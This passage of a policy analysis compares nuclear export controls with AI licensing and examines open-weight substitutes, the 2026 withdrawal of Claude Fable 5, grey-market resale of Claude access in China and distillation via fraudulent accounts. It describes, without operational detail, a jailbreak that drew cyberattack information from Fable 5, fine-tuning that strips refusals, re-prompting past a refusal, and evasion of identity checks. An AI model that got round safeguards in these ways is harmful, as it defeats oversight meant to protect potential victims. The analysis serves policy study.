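In the 1950s and 1960s, countries that sold nuclear technology competed for customers. India used this competition to get better equipment on easier terms, as Gheorghe recounts in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). It negotiated with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, let each know it had other offers, and refused to put its imported facilities under international inspection. A Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology were essential to the nuclear test India carried out in 1974.

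Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage by counting possible groups of bidders. A buyer that plays four suppliers against each other at a time has 210 possible groups if it can choose among ten suppliers, but only five if five suppliers remain. If all the suppliers agree on the same conditions, the buyer gains little from having a choice.

India's nuclear test led seven supplier countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 members by 2005. The group built on the work of the Zangger Committee, which had listed equipment that countries could export only if international inspectors would monitor its use. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the suppliers extended their controls to dual-use goods. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't simply buy from another country. But the group's rules are voluntary, and each government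 makes its own decisions. In 2008 the members followed the United States in exempting India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972 and hoped to follow India's route, using foreign help to build a large civilian nuclear industry. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, describes how the stricter rules after 1974 hindered this plan. France had agreed to build a plant that could separate plutonium, but later insisted on international inspection and, under American pressure, cancelled the contract in 1978.

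By then Pakistan had another option, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked in the Netherlands, had returned home in 1976 with stolen designs for enriching uranium and knowledge of which companies could supply the parts. Pakistan bought what it needed through front companies, false end users and embassies, according to a report discussed by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Many Western industrialists reasoned that if they refused to sell, someone else would. Pakistan's prime minister had asked for a bomb within three years, and the country had a basic nuclear weapon capability by 1987, 15 years after his request.

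Nuclear export controls helped shift Pakistan's effort from a French-built plant that inspectors would have monitored to a more dangerous channel, a secret plant that they could not monitor. The controls were not the only cause. Khan had offered his services in 1974, before the suppliers had agreed on strict rules, and Pakistan's leaders already thought the plutonium route was too slow.

Pakistan later moved to a better enrichment machine, which left Khan with surplus parts for the old one, and he began exporting equipment through many of the channels he had used for imports, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used manufacturers in Malaysia and South Africa, where the authorities did not enforce controls adequately, and Albright and Hinderstein found that it also recruited suppliers in Nuclear Suppliers Group countries.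 Iran and Libya came close to acquiring large enrichment plants before other governments could respond. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, warned that developing countries might eventually trade enough technology among themselves to make the controls irrelevant.

### Did the nuclear controls work?

Blackford argues that if the controls had been useless, Iran and Libya could have bought equipment from established suppliers and would not have needed Khan's network. Those suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Smuggling was also risky. The interception of a ship carrying enrichment parts to Libya helped persuade the Libyan government to reveal its nuclear programme, which it then gave up.

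Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. In the late 1970s, 12 countries either had or wanted the ability to build a bomb at short notice, or were trying to build one. Gheorghe argues that many of them would probably have succeeded without the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that the black market never came close to replacing legal trade. However, her study deliberately leaves aside why countries want nuclear weapons. Some may have lost interest for reasons unrelated to supply, such as alliances or the end of the Cold War, so the controls may have had less effect than she argues.

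The main sceptic is Kemp (2014), whose *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* examined how 20 countries developed gas centrifuges, the machines most enrichment programmes use. It concluded that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. Fourteen of the programmes needed few people and little equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The technology had stayed much the same for decades while countries' industrial skills improved. Kemp therefore wanted governments to pay more attention to why countries seek weapons.

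Kemp's evidence concerns what countries are able to do, so controls may still have delayed those that tried. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all went to considerable trouble to get foreign designs or parts, so they evidently thought building everything themselves would be slower or less certain. But his argument suggests that the delay shrinks over time.

### When export controls hold

The controls faced very different markets.

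| Condition | Encryption | Satellites | Nuclear equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Strong products already on sale in many countries | European alternatives, often with American parts | Few sources of complete plants |
| Number of suppliers | Hundreds of companies | A small number of large manufacturers | A small group of countries at first |
| Agreement among supplier countries | Partial | Very little | Broad but voluntary |
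| What the buyer needed | A copy of a program | A large machine and a launch | Specialised machinery, materials and skilled staff |

Three cases can't show how much each condition matters, because the conditions mostly changed together. India and Pakistan provide a better comparison, since both wanted similar equipment from some of the same countries. India bought it while suppliers were competing, and Pakistan lost its French plant after suppliers began to cooperate. Cooperation among suppliers therefore seems to matter even when the goods are scarce.

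Effective agreement among suppliers is much harder to achieve for software than for nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could make a buyer's task difficult even with a few countries outside it, but one willing seller with an internet connection was enough to supply encryption. Published AI models are like encryption in this respect, while the specialised chips used to train them are closer to nuclear machinery.

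Khan could copy the stolen designs as often as he liked, but his network's customers still needed thousands of precision parts. These had to be made in factories and carried by ship, which gave other governments a chance to find them.

Under US satellite export rules, a single American component brought a whole foreign satellite under American control, so manufacturers had a reason to avoid American suppliers even for minor parts. An AI law that required a licence for any product containing a licensed model, however small its role, would give foreign software companies the same reason to avoid licensed models.

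## Open-weight models as a substitute for licensed ones

How many users would replace a licensed model with an open-weight one depends on how good the downloadable models are, how much they cost to run and whether developers keep publishing new ones. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its best public model for almost three weeks, which unintentionally created a small test of this substitution.

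### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its customers, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or switch the model off. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can then pass copies on, and retraining a copy often undoes its training to refuse harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimated that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

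Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in a 2023 leak. The leak is now mainly of historical interest, because developers publish much stronger models on purpose. Meta soon released Llama 2, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first open model to approach the frontier.

A licensing authority has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights. If the authority withdraws the licence afterwards, the developer can take the files off its own site and stop updating the model, but existing copies keep working.

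### Where a rule can still apply

After a model's weights are published, a rule can still bind the websites that host them, the cloud companies that rent out hardware and the businesses that build products on the model. Cloud companies matter most for the strongest models, which are too large for an ordinary computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. But this limit on private users weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor performed as well as the best models had a year or less before.

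Businesses are easier to find than individuals, but their use of models can still be hard to check. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies widely used Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use was difficult to track. A supplier can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. The committee got documents and briefings from large companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, but a regulator would have more trouble getting the same information from thousands of small software firms.

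### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score and check how much earlier a closed model first reached it. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

Mozilla estimated a similar lag, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. For open-weight models, it was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

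Forecasts of when open-weight models will catch up with closed ones have a poor record. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin distrusted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the lag at 93 days. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

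The lag also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Cloutier and colleagues describe a longer cycle, in which a closed laboratory pulls ahead with a breakthrough and others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took about half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the first closed model, though three eras are too few to establish a trend. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best unreleased systems could be longer than these figures.

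If a regulator delays a closed model for longer than open-weight models lag behind it, customers can get something as good elsewhere before the closed model is released. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. A 30-day licensing delay would have cut Fable 5.1's lead to 34 days, and with a 90-day delay, the open-weight model would have come out 26 days before the licensed one. This assumes that Moonshot would have worked just as fast without being able to study its rivals' latest models.

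If a licence is meant to withhold one dangerous ability, the lag in that ability matters more than the general lag. AISI tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. On short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting real attacks.

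The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability about four months behind and its general ability about six. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the next version, trailed closed models by six or seven months on hacking. But the gap seems to have been smaller for at least one important skill. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Withholding such a model gives defenders a few valuable months to fix their software, but people who were refused access can eventually download a model with similar ability.

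The models they download may also have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got round the refusal by asking again. This is a reason to expect h_U, the break-even formula's term for harm per unit of activity outside the licensed market, to be higher for people who want to do harm.

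### What switching costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, but the savings are smaller than list prices suggest. In June 2026, a million output tokens (short chunks of text) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Claude Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). But Fable 5 was the stronger model, and some open-weight models use more tokens to do the same work. GLM-5.2 needed about 42,000 tokens for a task that took OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 16,000, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post on the June episode.

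For a fairer comparison, AISI looked at the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices for open-weight models can rise after customers switch to them. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase by an open-weight developer, according to Mozilla.

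Running a model oneself creates other burdens. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached use in a finished product 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaints were the cost of hardware (27%), security or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficult deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. These burdens are part of T, the extra cost of working outside the licensed market, and they fall most heavily on firms without specialist staff.

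A customer can avoid most of that work by paying a company to host the model, but a regulator can find and inspect that company, at least if it operates in the regulator's country. Hosting is therefore both the most convenient way to use an open-weight model and the easiest for a government to restrict.

Closed models keep some advantages that developers would lose by switching entirely to open-weight ones. In a comparison of professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of the facts hidden in a very long text, compared with 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many developers therefore use a cheap open-weight model for routine work and a closed one for harder problems.

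### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then used it to get information on carrying out a cyberattack, which prompted the government to act, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article on the dispute. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

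The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Better identity checks might have let it keep serving Americans.

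The government's letter did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, the order resembled Purdue's reformulation of OxyContin, which removed one source of a drug that other companies still sold. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

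On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the company added safeguards against the technique Amazon had found, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. The new Fable 5 passed some cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and some users complained that it had become worse at coding and at answering basic biology questions.

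The order is the closest thing to a direct test of displacement in AI, because a government suddenly removed a leading model while open-weight alternatives remained available. It differs from a licensing case in that it was an export control rather than a licence refusal, and it applied to a model already on sale.

### Where the customers went

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many companies' models through one interface. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each developer's weekly share of the text that customers sent. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

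The zero is wrong, because the older GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or about 1.8% of the total, according to the post's daily figures. The weekly shares for later in the month match the traffic of the new GLM-5.2 alone, so the calculation probably left out GLM-5.1. The table includes GLM-5.1 and gives two other figures calculated from the same data.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
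|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM's share as published | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| GLM's share including GLM-5.1 | 1.8% | 1.3% | about 8% | about 7% |
| Five Chinese companies' combined share, as published | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The corrected figures give much weaker support to the idea that customers switched from Anthropic to Chinese companies. GLM grew, but the combined share of the five Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent) fell slightly after the withdrawal, so much of GLM's growth could have come from customers of the other four. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% from the week of the launch and was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. Its share fell mainly because the whole market grew.

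The timing also suggests that customers were curious about a new product. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive. GLM's traffic reached 600 billion tokens the next day, then settled at around 330 billion even though Fable 5 was still unavailable. A popular launch can greatly increase usage without any ban. The research organisation RAND estimated that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, a figure the blog post repeats.

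Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter was already rising before the directive. It grew from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than 50% a year later, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Gordon reported that the platform's four most popular models in the week of the withdrawal were all from Chinese companies.

Even the corrected shares may be too high. The eight companies in the blog post's table account for almost exactly 100% of traffic in the first half of June, even though Alibaba, Nvidia and others also had models on the platform. In early June, Anthropic's share was about 12.3% and that of Chinese open-weight models was more than 45%, according to a price tracker from Digital Applied (2026). Both figures are about a third lower than the blog post's, as would be expected if the post's total omitted about a third of the traffic. The week-to-week changes are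 probably more reliable than the shares themselves.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. According to the blog post, it handled about 32 trillion tokens a week in late June, or less than 5 trillion a day. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily and see every price, so they probably switch more readily than a bank that has built its systems around Claude. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic don't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

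The withdrawal was only a mild shock because Fable 5 had been available for just three days, so few companies depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. For many customers, the nearest substitute was the older Claude model they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year of heavy use would probably drive away more customers.

The blog post's data end on 30 June, a day before Fable 5 returned, so they can't show whether users who had left came back. Use of open-weight models kept growing. In August, DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests on OpenRouter, and eight of the ten most-used models by volume had open weights, according to Mozilla. Growth was rapid both before and after the withdrawal, so the government's order can't have been the main cause.

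At most, the episode shows users switching products, not laboratories moving. Anthropic stayed, negotiated and added safeguards, and OpenAI also stayed when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

The effect on trust may have lasted longer. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, said it was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States until the rules became clearer. Z.ai used the withdrawal in its advertising, saying that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". The advertising shows that Z.ai, like the Estonian encryption firm in the 1990s, expected American rules to help it. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in the blog post, predicted "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers adding GLM-5.2 as one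 option among several.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

Open-weight models can replace new licensed models only if developers keep releasing good open-weight models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an API, according to a table by Epoch AI. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Publishing weights helps a company that is behind its competitors attract users and attention. Once its model is good enough to sell at a high price, the company has less reason to give the weights away.

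Some Chinese companies now also require large commercial users of their models to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, customers who had left the American market to avoid U.S. restrictions could face Chinese restrictions.

However, other developers may fill the gap. Mozilla reported that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon published Ergo in December. To end the supply, a government would have to persuade or compel every capable developer, in several countries, to stop. Even then, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, though these would fall further behind the frontier over time.

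Open-weight developers also depend partly on their competitors. Some train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and many use American chips. By November 2026, tighter American rules on overseas data centres and new technical barriers to distillation were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the same pressures across the industry. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

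A longer wait between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose a developer's model is two months behind when it comes out, and its replacement arrives six months later. The lag grows from two months to eight over that time and averages five. If the replacement takes a year, the average rises to eight months. Competing open-weight developers would reduce the effect by releasing models in between, unless the same restrictions slowed them too.

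Open-weight developers learn from the leading laboratories' models, which weakens the argument that licensing would simply let them take the lead. If licensing slowed the leading laboratories, open-weight developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But they also have research staff and ideas of their own, and nobody has measured how much they would slow down. They would slow down less if a licence delayed only the public release of a model, while published research and former employees continued to spread the methods behind it.

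### The American debate over a ban

Some American officials wanted to close this route by restricting open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Other proposals involved supply-chain rules and an official warning to businesses. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all these proposals, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

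The idea returned in 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. A senior official told reporters that the administration had not ruled out further action (Semafor, 2026, *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*). The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

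Senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The investigation found that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) in July that he did not support a ban.

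Both sides had commercial interests. A ban would have removed cheap competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, while open models create demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An August letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership in AI depended on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model. These interests are a reason to be cautious about either side's predictions, though they don't settle whether a ban would reduce danger.

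Among independent critics, Brookings warned that banning Chinese models would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Just Security argued that restricting American open-weight models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones without slowing China's progress. That shift is plausible for universities and small companies that can't afford to train their own models, but less so for users who need abilities that only closed models have.

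The administration backed down in August. Its voluntary framework for reviewing new models states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said this could help Chinese open-source companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Instead, the government relied on narrower measures, such as limits on its own purchasing, and on support for American alternatives. The first of the House Homeland Security Committee's November recommendations was also to build an American alternative, and the second was to find out which models companies were using.

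A ban on hosting and business use would probably have greatly reduced ordinary use, because most companies obey the law and many depend on cloud providers. It would have done much less to stop criminals. The hackers who broke into several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and an American ban would not have removed that model from their computers.

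## Resale of access to restricted models

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but many programmers in China still pay for closed American models that their makers refuse to sell there. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and OpenAI blocks direct access to its API, so resellers sell access on a grey market.

### Sellers and customers

The most detailed account of this market, Qian's May 2026 investigation *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a chain of small businesses. Some supply accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers and payment cards needed to open them. Resellers, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", run servers abroad that forward each customer's request to Anthropic as if it came from one of these accounts, then return the answer. Customers pay them in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Most businesses handle only one or two steps,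 so when Anthropic shuts one down, another can replace it.

The customers include students, professors, hobbyists, software companies and smaller resellers. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian said Chinese models were six to nine months behind and that programmers could easily tell the difference. These customers had lawful domestic alternatives, but that lag was enough to make them look elsewhere.

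Nobody has measured the size of the market. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resellers and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing such payments, also found that payments from wallets it suspected of links to China rose after new American models came out, but it could not confirm why.

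Reselling Claude violates both Anthropic's terms of service and Chinese rules that require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that most resellers go unpunished.

### Why resold access is cheaper

Resold access to Claude usually costs 70–90% less than the official price, with resellers often charging one yuan for a dollar's worth of use. Illegal guns in Chicago, by contrast, cost several times as much as legal ones. AI resellers avoid much of the cost of the product, unlike the drug sellers in Becker and colleagues' model.

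They do this partly by paying less than the list price. They collect free credits for new accounts, use discounts, buy other people's unused allowances and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some accounts were opened with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, reports that a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard also attributed the discounts to free trials and stolen cards. Its main source was a single Chinese forum thread.

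Resellers can also cheat. A customer who pays for the best Claude model may get answers from a cheaper one, or pay for more tokens than the task needed. Some of this excess is innocent, because a reseller that switches between accounts loses stored context that Anthropic would otherwise have charged for at a much lower rate.

Resellers may also make money from their customers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, including long records of programmers working on real problems. A developer could use these records to train another model. Several Chinese developers have said that the profit comes from selling logs and that cheap access merely attracts customers. Qian could not verify that resellers systematically sell logs, or identify the buyers, but datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source circulate online. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese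 laboratories had bought transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The allegation supports the developers' account, though Anthropic has an interest in the dispute.

### What customers receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether unofficial services supply the models they advertise. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used an unofficial service. They then searched other published code for these services' web addresses and eventually found 17 services used in 187 papers. Anonymous operators ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

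The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025. To identify the model behind each endpoint, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, meaning that their answers most resembled a model other than the one advertised. When the researchers tried the test on models they controlled, it wrongly failed endpoints that served the advertised model only 3% of the time. Errors at that rate would explain about one of the 11 failures.

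Failing the identification test did not always mean customers got a worse model. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open-weight model, yet it scored only about two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse, so the identification may have been wrong.

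Quality fell most on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the three unofficial services. All three services passed the identity test for Gemini-2.5-flash, although Qian cites the fall as evidence that resellers swap models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have saved money by limiting how much the model reasoned before answering, but did not confirm this. The other models they tested on medical and legal questions lost much less accuracy.

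Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy customers lost, although a sample this small could miss a modest relationship. The results also cover only three services, chosen partly for their popularity, so the rest of the market could be better or worse.

The audit does not show that resold models are consistently more likely to comply with harmful requests. On one set of requests disguised to get past safeguards, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the unofficial services. On another test, GPT-5-mini's score rose on one unofficial service, but only from 0.02 to 0.04. If resold access is more dangerous, it is probably because the provider doesn't know who is using the model.

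### Identity checks

Know-your-customer checks are identity checks a provider makes before selling a service. Anthropic requires a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian found that each new requirement created business for people who could supply accounts that met it.

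A provider such as Anthropic can check who opened an account without knowing who is using it. If someone misuses a resold account, the provider sees the reseller's server instead of the real user. It can ban the account, but the reseller can move its customers to another within hours. Someone planning an attack could also spread the work over several accounts, so that no single request looks suspicious. Qian argues that terrorists could hide among ordinary customers this way, but gives no example.

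Anthropic still has more control than the developer of an open-weight model, because its safeguards apply to every request that reaches Claude. It loses that control when a reseller secretly sends a request to an open-weight model instead.

The market also exposes people to harms unrelated to AI. Customers hand private code and documents to unidentified sellers, who could use them for fraud or blackmail. Criminals can reuse identity data gathered for AI accounts to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people whose identities were used in legal trouble.

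### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Some of the customers are allegedly AI laboratories that use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to improve an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the project and notes that distillation is not illegal. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems.

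In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

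On 23 April the White House made a similar accusation. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that groups based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Defense One (2026) pointed out that the memo named no companies.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. A limit on each account's use would therefore do little to stop such a campaign unless it also restricted ordinary customers. Anthropic says it looks for similar requests and shared timing across many accounts. By September, it had attributed 151 million of the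 nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The increase could reflect better detection as well as more distillation.

These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has published only part of its evidence. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials, in talks with American officials in July, defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the accusations reflected American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

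People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Safeguards against distillation reportedly helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which is some evidence that distillation matters. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in late November, and said a new design let the model match others about three to four times its size, according to The Business Times. Losing access to American models may therefore slow a laboratory without stopping it.

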